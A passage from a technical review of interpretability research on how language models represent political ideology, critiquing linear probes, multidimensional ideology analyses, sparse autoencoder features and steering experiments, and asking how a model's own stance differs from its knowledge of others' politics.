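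A linear probe with 4,096 weights may be able to memorise a label for each of a thousand authors if their tweets are recognisable, even though it can't memorise arbitrary labels for 150,000 separate tweets. To test for this with Hewitt and Liang's method, researchers would assign each member of Congress a random party, attach it to all of that member's tweets, and measure how well a probe predicts it on tweets it was not trained on. A high AUC would mean that author identity accounts for part of Tam's 0.935. Keeping all of a member's tweets in the same fold would prevent this.

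The problem has come up before in political text analysis. *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2010) discusses a 2007 study that used speeches to classify the most liberal and most conservative US senators with up to 94% accuracy. But 44 of the 50 senators in the study's test set were also in its training data, and accuracy on moderates was as low as 52%.

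### Words, topics and being in opposition

Tweets also reveal the author's party through vocabulary and subject matter. A tweet that mentions "my @SenateGOP colleagues" identifies its author as a Republican, and one about the southern border is more likely to come from a Republican, whatever view it expresses. Tam found that the lowest layers predict party poorly, but this is weak evidence that surface words aren't enough, because the probes read only the last token, and in those layers attention has had little chance to bring information there from the rest of the tweet. A classifier based on word counts would be a better baseline, but Tam doesn't report one. Layout can matter too, since formal, numbered text scores as slightly Republican along Tam's direction.

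Hirst and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead. They trained a classifier on word counts from speeches in the Canadian Parliament of 1997 to 2000, when the Liberals governed and the conservative parties were in opposition. They combined each member's speeches into one document, so no speaker was in both the training and the test data. On English transcripts of question period, the classifier distinguished liberals from conservatives with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for always guessing the larger group.

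Then they tested the classifier on the Parliament of 2006 to 2008, when the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. Accuracy fell to 43.3%, below the 55.8% that always guessing the larger group would give. Training on the later Parliament and testing on the earlier one gave 34.5%. In both Parliaments, "we" and "member" indicated the governing party, while "prime", as in "prime minister", indicated the opposition. The classifier had mostly learned the language of attack and defence. Adding the left-wing parties to the conservative opposition in the earlier Parliament reduced accuracy only from 96.9% to 95.6%.

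Tam's tweets cover a period in which the Democrats held the White House until January 2017, lost it for four years and then regained it. Each party was in power for part of the period and in opposition for the rest, so a probe can't rely entirely on a hostile or cheerful tone, provided that the tweets are spread reasonably evenly over time. It can still learn whom each party attacks. In Tam's later analysis, one of the most informative Republican features responds to attacks on Joe Biden and another to the language of opposition. These features would help little in identifying a Republican tweet from 2018, when the Republicans held the White House.

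Results from Canada suggest that mixing periods only partly solves the problem. When Hirst and colleagues pooled the two Parliaments, a classifier trained on members who had sat in just one reached 81.7% on question period. For members who had sat in both, most of whom had therefore changed roles, the figure was 66.9%, barely above the 64.0% baseline.

This result casts doubt on Tam's probe but doesn't refute it, because word counts are much cruder than a language model's activations, and Hirst and colleagues suggest that weaker party discipline may make American debates more ideological than Canadian ones. The University of Toronto's page *Professor of Computational Linguistics*, which summarises Hirst's research, adds that classification became more ideological in the European Parliament, which has no government and opposition benches. Researchers could check Tam's probe by training it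 on tweets from the Trump presidency and testing it on tweets from Biden's. An AUC that stayed near 0.9 would largely answer the objection, while one below 0.5 would repeat the Canadian result. They could run a broader version of the test on the dataset in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024), which labels speeches from 29 parliaments by left-right orientation and by whether the speaker's party was in government.

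### Comparing the yardsticks

How exposed a probe is to each of these problems depends on its labels.

| Label | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | Who votes with whom | Party pressure, protest votes |
| Ad Fontes rating | Analysts' judgements of articles | Perceptions and reputation |
| Party of a tweet's author | Membership of one of two parties | Style, topic and period |
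| Questionnaire answer | Agreement with a set statement | Wording and answer format |

DW-NOMINATE is the only one of the four that directly ranks members of the same party, but its scores reflect more than belief. A left-wing Democrat who joins the Republicans to vote down a compromise bill moves toward the Republicans on the scale, even if the two sides had opposite reasons. Part of the weak within-party agreement could therefore be due to DW-NOMINATE itself. Votes are also less informative in some countries, for example in Canada, where party discipline is so strong that predicting a member's votes amounts to predicting the member's party, as Hirst and colleagues point out.

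Other scales for the same politicians give somewhat different rankings. O'Hagan and Schein found that GPT-3.5's scores for senators had a correlation of 0.97 with a scale based on votes, 0.94 with one based on campaign donations, and 0.88 with one based on the words of their speeches. Within each party, the scores agreed less with the donation and speech scales than with the vote scale, and agreement was lowest for the speeches of Republicans.

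Tam's labels record only party, so they can't be used to test whether the probe ranks members of the same party by ideology. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets and might not match other notions of political leaning, but argues that its effects on generated text show it is a real part of the model's computation. That may be true, but a direction that represented only party rhetoric would also change the text. An easy check would be to average the probe's scores for each member's tweets and compare the averages with DW-NOMINATE scores, separately for Democrats and Republicans.

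Questionnaire items vary in quality. The Political Compass has 61 statements, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025). One of them, "There is now a worrying fusion of information and entertainment", is a complaint that people on the left or the right might make. The choice of test can also change the conclusion. Barmettler found that models looked progressive on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and centrist on actual referendums.

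*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It used the parties' own votes to fit a formula that predicts political scientists' ratings of those parties, then applied the formula to the models' votes. This puts models and parties on one scale, on the assumption that a model's yes or no reflects the same underlying position as a party's.

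### Tests for an ideology probe

A sound ideology probe should pass at least these tests:

1. It ranks politicians within each party, and does so better than a control probe fitted to scores shuffled within the party.
2. It works on authors who are absent from the training data, and in periods when the other party holds power.
3. It beats a word-count classifier on the same texts and separates opposing statements about the same topic. Kim and colleagues' coloured essays are informal evidence on the second point.
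4. It can place people whose scores the model can't have memorised, such as members elected after its training data end, from speeches with the names removed.
5. It agrees with a second yardstick that has different flaws. Kim and colleagues' probes do this for news outlets, at least as far as telling left from right.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam reports results for the first two tests. Both need only existing data, and the first doesn't require running the model again if the researchers have kept the probes' predictions.

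## One left-right axis or several dimensions

The probes described so far reduce politics to one number, from left to right. But taxes and abortion are separate issues, and a model might represent them along separate directions. If it does represent economic and social views separately, an intervention that deletes one direction would leave the other in place.

### American lawmakers and everyone else

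A single left-right axis describes American politicians well. The first dimension of DW-NOMINATE captures most of the variation in their votes, and the probes that Kim and colleagues trained on it also ranked news outlets. Zhang argues that if one direction works for names, statements, portraits and Twitter images, the model has probably learned a single ideological dimension shared by all of them. Ordinary voters in Western countries also show some of this structure. Enke (2020) finds that their policy views correlate across issues in very similar ways, and attributes part of the pattern to moral universalism, meaning how constant people's altruism and trust stay as social distance grows.

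However, votes can fall along one line even when opinions don't. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, makes this point by citing Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks. They showed that when parties are strongly polarised, a one-dimensional summary fits the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. Nearly every member of Congress who is on the left on taxes is also on the left on abortion, so a probe trained on such votes could find a direction for economic views, social views or party membership, and any of the three would predict the scores.

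People outside Congress are more often left-wing on economic issues and right-wing on social ones, or the reverse. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research that finds separate economic and social dimensions among Americans, with libertarians on the right economically and the left socially, and communitarians the opposite. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, analyzed surveys from 99 nations and found that right-wing cultural and economic attitudes were negatively correlated more often than positively. Votes in the European Parliament also reveal a second dimension, support for or opposition to European integration, but Nourji probed only the left-right scores.

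One direction may be enough to represent left-right differences within a single issue. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined activations from Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on globalisation and the economy. For each issue, it found left, centre and right in roughly that order along a dominant direction. But it plotted the two issues separately, so the plots don't show whether the issues share a direction.

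### Why a better probe doesn't prove a second dimension

Tam infers that ideology is represented along several dimensions because the trained probe (an AUC of 0.945) outperforms the difference of the party averages (0.715). But the trained probe is also a single direction, so its higher score can't show that one direction is too few.

A small example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the author's party and the tweet's length, and the second only on length. Republican tweets average one unit higher than Democratic tweets on the first number and the same on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each party, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because length affects both.

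If this variation follows a normal distribution, the AUC of any direction is

AUC = Φ(*gap* / (√2 × *spread*))

Here *gap* is the distance between the party averages along the direction, *spread* is the standard deviation within a party, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Along (1, 0), the gap and the spread are both 1, so the AUC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

A trained probe can do better by using the second number to cancel the effect of length. The best direction is (1, −0.9), which subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first. The gap is still 1, because the parties don't differ on the second number. But the variance within each party falls to

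1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The spread is now 0.44, and the AUC rises to Φ(1.62), or 0.95. The two AUCs are almost as far apart as Tam's, although the parties differ on only one number.

Tam also reports that the trained direction is stable. From layer 14 onward, the directions fitted in different cross-validation folds have a cosine similarity of about 0.90 or more, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Some agreement was inevitable because any two of the five fits share three-quarters of their training tweets. Still, a single well-defined party direction would produce this result.

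Another test is to remove the first direction and look for remaining signal, but the result depends on which direction the researcher removes. In the example, deleting the component along the probe's direction, (1, −0.9), leaves enough party information for an AUC of 0.63. Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves only the second number, on which the parties have the same average, and the AUC drops to 0.5. For any two-way label, a linear probe has no signal left to use once the two averages coincide, so a researcher can't find a second linear dimension from party labels alone.

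The same arithmetic applies to Tam's ablations, which remove the probe's direction. Some completions still had a political lean afterwards. One of Tam's explanations is that partisanship occupies additional dimensions, but some lean could remain even if it occupied only one.

To show that a model represents several political dimensions, a researcher needs a second label besides party. One test is to remove the difference between the party averages from the activations and check whether what remains predicts something else, such as a member's rank within the party or position on trade. Another is to fit separate directions for economic and social views and apply both to libertarian essays. The directions should place those essays on opposite sides if they are distinct dimensions, and on the same side if they are versions of one left-right axis.

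### Four dimensions with separate labels

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, labelled four dimensions separately. They took the dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz, and gave each a left and a right pole. They then collected 970 headlines on 17 topics from AllSides, a website that rates the political slant of news, and had GPT-4o write statements about each headline from both poles, about 10,000 in total.

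The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They took the activation at the last token and extracted a vector in three ways:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activation for right-wing statements from the average for left-wing ones.
- Representation engineering (RepE) takes the difference within each left-right pair of statements and finds the line along which those differences vary most, called the first principal component.
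- Linear probing fits a logistic regression to the left and right labels.

The table gives each method's accuracy in Llama-3-8B on statements held out from training, at its best layer.

| Dimension (left / right) | Topics | CAA | RepE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (equality / market) | Jobs, taxes, banking | 97.1% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic (globe / nation) | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics | 98.2% | 83.0% | 99.1% |
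| Civil (liberty / authority) | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech | 86.8% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| Society (progress / tradition) | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues | 87.1% | 80.8% | 96.5% |

Averaged over the four dimensions, the probes scored between 92% and 96% in every model, while CAA ranged from 64% to 92% and RepE from 50% to 84%. The comparison is a little unfair to CAA and RepE, because they classify a statement by whether its score is above or below zero, while the probe can use a different cutoff. In Gemma-1B, CAA scored 51% on the diplomatic dimension and the probe scored 96%. CAA's direction might have ranked the statements quite well but put nearly all of them on the same side of zero.

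The probes performed worst on the civil dimension in all eight models. This may be partly because the labels class liberty as left-wing and authority as right-wing. That fits abortion, but on guns the American right is usually the side that appeals to liberty.

Hu and colleagues also looked for places where the poles of different dimensions overlap. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 20, "market", a right-wing pole, is mixed with "liberty", a left-wing one. Using RepE, they report a cosine similarity between the vectors for equality and authority of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. It isn't certain which concepts these numbers describe, because the legend to the heatmap in their 2026 AAAI paper lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition, but not equality.

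They call these overlaps confounds and conclude that their method separates them in the later layers. But some of the overlap may be real. A planned economy needs a powerful state, while free markets and free speech both limit state power. The vocabulary also overlaps, since "regulation" is one of the terms used to define both equality and authority.

A low cosine similarity is also not strong evidence of separate dimensions. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) both detect party and nothing else political, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.74. When vectors have thousands of numbers, correlated noise can make the similarity between two such vectors much lower.

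The best evidence for the four-way split comes from statements that GPT-4o didn't write for the training set. These were based on the 8values questionnaire and AllSides' "Rate Your Bias" exercise. A single left-right probe also did fairly well on the ordinary test statements, but its accuracy fell on the new ones, while the separate probes remained accurate. This suggests that mixing the dimensions during training loses useful information. However, 8values also supplied the definitions of the poles, so the new test isn't fully independent of the training data.

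One version of the comparison tests each probe only on its own dimension, where it has the advantage of a familiar subject. Another tests every probe on all the new statements together. High accuracy on this second test would favour a shared axis, because an economic probe that correctly sorts statements about abortion must be using something the two issues have in common. A model could well have both a shared left-right component and issue-specific ones, as work on general and topic-specific neurons also suggests.

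### Political directions across languages

A multilingual model could have one set of political directions for all languages or a different set for each. Questionnaire results give some support to a shared set. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass, but usually didn't change the order of its assigned political personas. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' broad positions were fairly stable across English, Spanish and French, although their exact coordinates moved.

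*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared models' moral assessments of political figures in several languages. One component, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, explained 54.7% of the variation across model-language pairs. This main axis is strong, but it leaves almost half the variation unexplained. All three studies measure what models write, so a shared internal direction is only one possible explanation for the results.

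In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce political slant in many languages with one steering vector. They aligned each language's activations with the English ones using an orthogonal transformation, which can rotate or reflect the activations but preserves the distances between them. They then computed a shared vector from biased toward neutral activations and added it while the model was generating text. They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

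After steering, the models' average positions were much closer to zero. The average over 62 Political Compass statements went from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese, from −1.10 to −0.37 in English and from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu. The scale runs from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left or libertarian and positive scores mean right or authoritarian, so the scale merges two dimensions into one.

The method itself aligns the languages, so the result doesn't show that they already shared a political direction. The shared vector worked more evenly than separate vectors for each language, especially in Asian languages, which may reflect some common structure. A direct test would fit a direction on English activations and apply it to Zulu ones without any transformation. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that using English as the reference may give the other languages an English-centred slant.

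Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A probe trained on the passages for and against then scored the neutral passages between −1 and 1. The average of these scores is the neutral point, which shows how close the model's neutral writing is to its own passages for and against the position in that language.

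The probe's inputs are vectors from three separate embedding models, made by Cohere, Alibaba and Google, which turn a finished passage into a list of numbers. Because the probe doesn't use the activations of the 11 models, the study can include commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders, but it measures the politics of their text and not how they represent politics internally. Human raters' scores for individual passages correlated with the probe's at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two humans. The correlation was higher, at 0.51 to 0.77, for scores averaged over whole topics.

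The neutral point depended far more on the wording of a request than on its language. Differences among the ten prompts for each combination of language, topic and model accounted for 88% of the total variation. The remaining 12% was systematic, and language accounted for 62% of that, topic for 26% and model for 12%.

The models also shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models correlated with the eleventh's at 0.61. But all of them received the same translated prompts, so part of the shared pattern could come from the translations. After correcting for sampling noise, Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284, while swapping near-synonyms within a language moved it by 0.163.

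Nearly all of the language effect differed from topic to topic, and they conclude that no language is uniformly more conservative than another. Their coding of the topics doesn't support this conclusion. They coded as "for" any support for migration, gender policies and environmental policies, and also for national identity, defence operations and security measures. Suppose a model's neutral passages in one language were 0.2 further left on every topic. Those passages would move 0.2 toward the "for" side on migration and 0.2 away from it on national identity. These shifts would cancel out in the language's average, and a uniform move to the left would appear as a difference between topics. Recoding each topic from left to right and repeating the analysis would show how much of the language effect lies along a single political axis.

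## Breaking the partisan direction into features

A party score can't show what produced it. A tweet might score as Republican because it attacks the tax authorities, names a Republican colleague, or uses a numbered list. Tam used sparse autoencoders to split the score into features like these. The autoencoders are trained without party labels, so they learn a feature for a partisan theme only if it helps reconstruct the language model's activations.

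### Training the autoencoder

Tam trained a separate autoencoder on the tweet activations from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each autoencoder converts the 4,096 numbers at a tweet's last token into strengths for 32,768 features. It is called a TopK autoencoder because it keeps only the *k* largest strengths, here 64, and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between each activation and its rebuilt version by adjusting the feature vectors, the constant added to every rebuilt activation, and the rule for calculating strengths. A feature "fires" on a tweet if its strength is above zero.

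The limit on *k* can remove political information from the rebuilt activation. The small dictionary used earlier has "health care" at (1, 0), "taxes" at (0, 1) and "cooking" at (0.8, −0.6). If each strength is the feature's multiply-and-add score with the activation, then the activation (3, 2) gives strengths of 3, 2 and 1.2. With *k* = 2, the autoencoder keeps health care and taxes and rebuilds (3, 2) exactly. With *k* = 1, it keeps only health care and rebuilds (3, 0), so the score along the political direction (0.6, 0.8) falls from 3.4 to 1.8. Training penalizes the error regardless of whether the lost part was political.

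Tam's first version used an older method, which puts no limit on the number of features but penalizes their total strength:

loss = (squared rebuilding error) + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

This version rebuilt the activations well, but more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features fired on the average activation, too many for anyone to use to interpret a tweet. A penalty on total strength doesn't cap the number of active features, so thousands of weak ones can stay on if *λ* is too small. A larger *λ* might have helped, but Tam switched to TopK, which fixes that number directly and comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

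### How much party information survives

Tam fitted a second party probe to the feature strengths and compared it with the probe on the raw activations. At layer 18, the AUC was 0.911 for the features and 0.935 for the raw activations, so the features kept about 94% of the original probe's margin over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). At the last layer, both AUCs were about 0.94.

Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the network and consolidates into fewer features by the end. The results fit that account, but they would also fit if activations at the last layer were easier to reconstruct. Tam doesn't report the reconstruction error for each layer, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

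### The leading features

Tam ranked the features at layer 18 by the size of their weights in the second probe to find the most partisan ones, then read the thirty tweets that activated each top feature most strongly. Five of the top ten had a recognisable political theme. The table lists these five and one of the others.

| Feature | Party of its top 30 tweets | Tam's description |
|---|---|---|
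| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the Biden administration |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | Opposition framing |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 Democratic | Social justice, abortion and guns |
| 7612 | Split 16 to 14 | Heated rhetoric from both parties |

Tam attributes feature 7612's high rank to how much its strength varies, since it doesn't consistently point to either party. The probe might instead use it to cancel general anger out of features such as 9036, much as a probe can cancel out a tweet's length.

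Tam's descriptions rest on each feature's thirty top tweets, which are a small sample. With 64 features active on each of 190,491 tweets, the average feature fires on about 370 of them. A split of 30 to 0 is far too lopsided to be chance if the tweets are independent, but they may not be. Tam doesn't report how many different members wrote them, and a feature for one senator's habitual phrasing would also produce the same split.

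The descriptions also changed between Tam's two papers. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes feature 19268 as being about voting rights and democracy, while *The Neutral Mask* describes it as being about progressive legislative advocacy. Only the second description suggests that the feature should fire on a tweet promoting a higher minimum wage. Tam calls the labelling interpretive, and neither paper tests the labels on new tweets.

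### What a party score is made of

The dictionary also allows an activation's score on the party direction to be split into a sum:

score = (constant's score) + (strength × score of each active feature) + (score of the rebuilding error)

Tam did this for the instruction-tuned model on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking steak. The average score was 0.169, which is on the Republican side, although the model's answers were balanced.

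| Part of the score | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Rebuilding error | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for a sentence about steak as for one about abortion, so it isn't evidence of a leaning on either. Tam explains it as the average position of congressional tweets on the party direction. That is hard to reconcile with Tam's figures, because the constant, 0.114, is higher than even the Republican tweets' average of 0.080. The constant is fitted, so it need not equal the tweets' average position.

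The features' net contribution is small because their effects nearly cancel. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score toward the Republicans by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it toward the Democrats by a total of 0.191. The five political features in the earlier table are not among them, because they didn't fire in the tuned model on any of the 84 prompts.

Feature 32143 accounts for 79% of the remainder. Its top tweets cover subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they share a format of numbered points, formal language and cited sources. Republicans wrote eighteen of the twenty tweets for which Tam gives a party. The tuned model often answers in numbered lists, so Tam reasonably attributes this contribution to format rather than opinion. The feature supplies only about 8% of the total when contributions in both directions are counted, so it is less dominant than the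 79% suggests.

Style and policy are hard to separate along this direction. Tam compared how far equal pushes along different features would move the party score. Feature 9036 moved it by 1.46 and feature 19268 by 1.28. Two features that Tam classes as style moved it by similar amounts, 1.29 and 1.16. A push along the whole party direction moved it by 12, so no single theme comes close to accounting for the direction. The line between style and policy is also debatable, since Tam describes one of the "style" features as energy, taxes and spending.

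### Political features in general-purpose dictionaries

A dictionary learned from congressional tweets will mostly contain themes that members of Congress tweet about. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limitation by using public, general-purpose dictionaries for two base models, with about 32,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B and 16,000 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For politics, it used TwinViews-13k, a dataset that pairs left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones.

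For every feature, the researchers divided the variance between left-leaning and right-leaning statements by the variance within each group, and kept the 128 features with the highest ratios. They then trained 50 linear classifiers on different samples of the data and averaged their weights to find the most useful features. They built a steering vector from these features alone and adjusted it so that it moved left-leaning statements toward the right-leaning average without making the text less fluent.

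The table gives the five features with the largest weights in each model's final vector. Steering ran only from left to right, so a negative weight means the vector turns a feature down to make text more conservative.

| Rank | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colonisation and its effects (−3.91) | Historical injustice and race (−22.32) |
| 2 | Exercise and fitness (−1.73) | Capitalism and its critiques (−9.11) |
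| 3 | Clashes within the Democratic Party (1.10) | Medical research (7.47) |
| 4 | Political commentary, especially on women's rights (1.06) | Slavery and its history (−7.44) |
| 5 | Debates about equality and rights (0.81) | Essential characteristics (5.65) |

Both vectors work largely by suppressing themes common in left-wing writing about history, which makes political sense. But fitness and medical research are odd entries, Llama's sixth feature is punctuation, and Gemma's vector suppresses "freedom and individual liberty" to make text more right-wing. Either the labels are wrong, or these features help steer the text for reasons that have little to do with their themes.

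Steering with these vectors succeeded 60.5% of the time for Llama, compared with 45.2% for the best of four other steering methods, and 55.0% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 39.3%. An output counted as a success if GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged that it took a clearly right-leaning position, stayed on the topic and wasn't repetitive or incoherent. He and colleagues don't report how often unsteered text met the same standard.

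The judge may also have counted text about conservatives as conservative. Given a statement in favour of progressive taxation, the steered Llama model wrote about a Republican politician's bill to abolish Arizona's income tax. He et al. present this as a successful example, though it reads more like a news report than an argument.

He and colleagues tested the final adjustment, which optimizes the selected features' weights for steering, on film reviews. Without steering, 12.3% of Llama's continuations of negative reviews turned positive. A vector made from the selected features without the adjustment raised this only to 13.7%, while the full method raised it to 63.2%. In that task at least, features that distinguished positive from negative reviews well did little to change the text without the adjustment. The researchers didn't report the same comparison for politics.

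### Features in larger models

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence from a developer's own commercial model. It covers 29 of the millions of features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. The researchers varied the strength of each feature from −5 to 5 on their scale and recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

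Some features had the expected effect. Turning up the "pro-life" feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and turning up the "left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced them by 47. But the pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased them by only 3.9. The pro-life feature didn't appear to fire on text about immigration, so the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably predict the effect of turning it up.

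The label may still be right, though, because plain instructions about one issue also changed the model's answers on another. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, told the model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% when told that it generally opposed abortion. The pattern was uneven, since telling it that it strongly supported abortion rights gave 41%. Still, the results suggest that the model links the two issues no matter how researchers bring up abortion.

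Developers have since released dictionaries for larger open models, which outsiders could use to repeat this work. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes one for a model almost nine times the size of Tam's. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These tools are general-purpose, and research on political features has still mostly used small models. For example, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared the richness of political features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT.

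### Labels, dictionary size and cause

He et al. took their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dictionaries and descriptions of the features, many written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini labeled one feature of Llama 3 8B Instruct "references to political processes and issues", but the label has no score for how well it predicts when the feature fires. Anthropic's list for Claude 3 Sonnet includes two features for "republicanism", which could refer to the American party or to the theory of government without a monarch.

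*Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, sets a stricter standard, calling a feature interpretable if its values track whether a single concept is present. Tam's feature 12677 doesn't meet this standard. The tweets that activate it most strongly are about social justice, but in the base model it also fired, more weakly, on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. There may be no sharp line between meaningful features and the rest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scored every feature in one layer of Gemma 2 9B for coherence and found that the scores varied continuously, with no natural cutoff.

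The list of themes also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger one may split "gun policy" into background checks and school shootings, while a smaller one may merge it with crime. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over from a general one, so a gun policy feature might not activate on tweets about school shootings. The list can vary even when the size is fixed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Tam used 32,768 features throughout and doesn't report retraining with a different random start, so it isn't known whether feature 9036 would reappear.

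A feature can predict party well without affecting what the model writes. When Tam added features 9036 and 19268 to the activations during writing, the base model's text became partisan on political prompts, but the tuned model's text stayed balanced. To find out whether the model normally relies on feature 9036, researchers would have to remove it from the activations where it fires and see whether the attacks on the administration become milder.

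## The model's own stance and its knowledge of other people's politics

A historian can rank senators from left to right without sharing any senator's views, and a language model might do the same. The probes that Kim and colleagues fitted to lawmakers such as Elizabeth Warren could be just as accurate in a model whose own answers leaned right or didn't lean either way.

In a chat, the activations might also represent the user's politics. That makes four sets of political views to distinguish, and each needs a different experiment.

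| Whose politics | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The author of a text the model reads | The author's party | Topic, task and user |
| A person the model writes as | The name or role in the prompt | Question and user |
| The user | What the user reveals about their politics | Question and the model's instructions |
| The assistant itself | Whether the model endorses a statement by default | Topic, with no role and a user who reveals nothing |

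It is difficult to train a probe for the assistant's own politics because a probe needs examples with different labels, and a model has only one default character. Researchers could compare topics on which the model's answers lean left with topics on which they lean right, but the probe might then learn the topics instead. They could also show the model both sides of each issue and label each statement by whether the model endorses it. This works only if the model takes the right-leaning side on some issues, because otherwise the endorsed statements are the same as the left-wing ones.

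### From simulated lawmakers to the model's own voice

When the model isn't writing as a politician, Kim and colleagues' lawmaker probes still respond to political passages in its essays, and pushing activations along the probes' directions moves its completions of "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that" to the left or right.

Most of the essays set out other people's arguments, but one on abortion ends with an assertion in the model's own voice that every woman should have access to safe and legal abortion. A useful test would compare the probe's score on that assertion with its score on the same words attributed to "pro-choice advocates". If the scores matched, the probe would be measuring the content of the argument regardless of who endorsed it.

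The steering result shows that the direction can change what the model writes, but not that it sets the model's default stance. Steering the model to the left may have much the same effect as telling it to write as a Democrat, and any model that can imitate Democrats would respond to such steering.

The lawmaker prompt may also leave out much of what makes the assistant distinctive, because it has the model quote someone rather than play a part. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three settings in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model: answering as the ordinary assistant, playing a persona such as a janitor or an English teacher, and writing a story about a character. The assistant shared 44 of the features that distinguished the settings in a middle layer with the personas, and only 7 with the story characters. A few features that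 pushed text toward typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help, were active in the middle and later layers for the personas but not for the story characters.

None of this concerned politics, and there were only five of these assistant features in the middle layer and two in the later one. But if quoting a lawmaker resembles writing a story character, the lawmaker probes were fitted to activations that contain little of the assistant. Researchers could refit the probes with the instruction "You are Elizabeth Warren" and test whether the new probes predict the model's default answers better.

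Kozlowski and colleagues check which end of the political scale the model associates with "us", which helps distinguish taking a side from knowing the scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, "us" aligned with the liberal end under the liberal instruction (a cosine similarity of 0.52) and with the conservative end under the conservative one (0.48). Without an instruction, the similarity was close to zero, as it was for "good". So the default model has a left-right axis but doesn't clearly mark either end as its own side. It could still take sides on issues, since a model might favour a higher minimum wage without associating the word "liberal" with "good".

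### Speakers, listeners and the default character

Language models can represent one person's viewpoint separately from another's. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested this with stories in which a character's beliefs may differ from the facts. For example, if someone takes the milk out of the fridge while Anna is away, she still thinks it is there. Separate linear probes on attention heads in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could detect what the main character believes and what an all-knowing "oracle" would believe, though they generally did better on the oracle's beliefs. Unlike a model's opinion on abortion, however, the oracle's beliefs follow from the story in the prompt.

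*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design needed to study politics. The researchers studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then found a direction for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was to speak.

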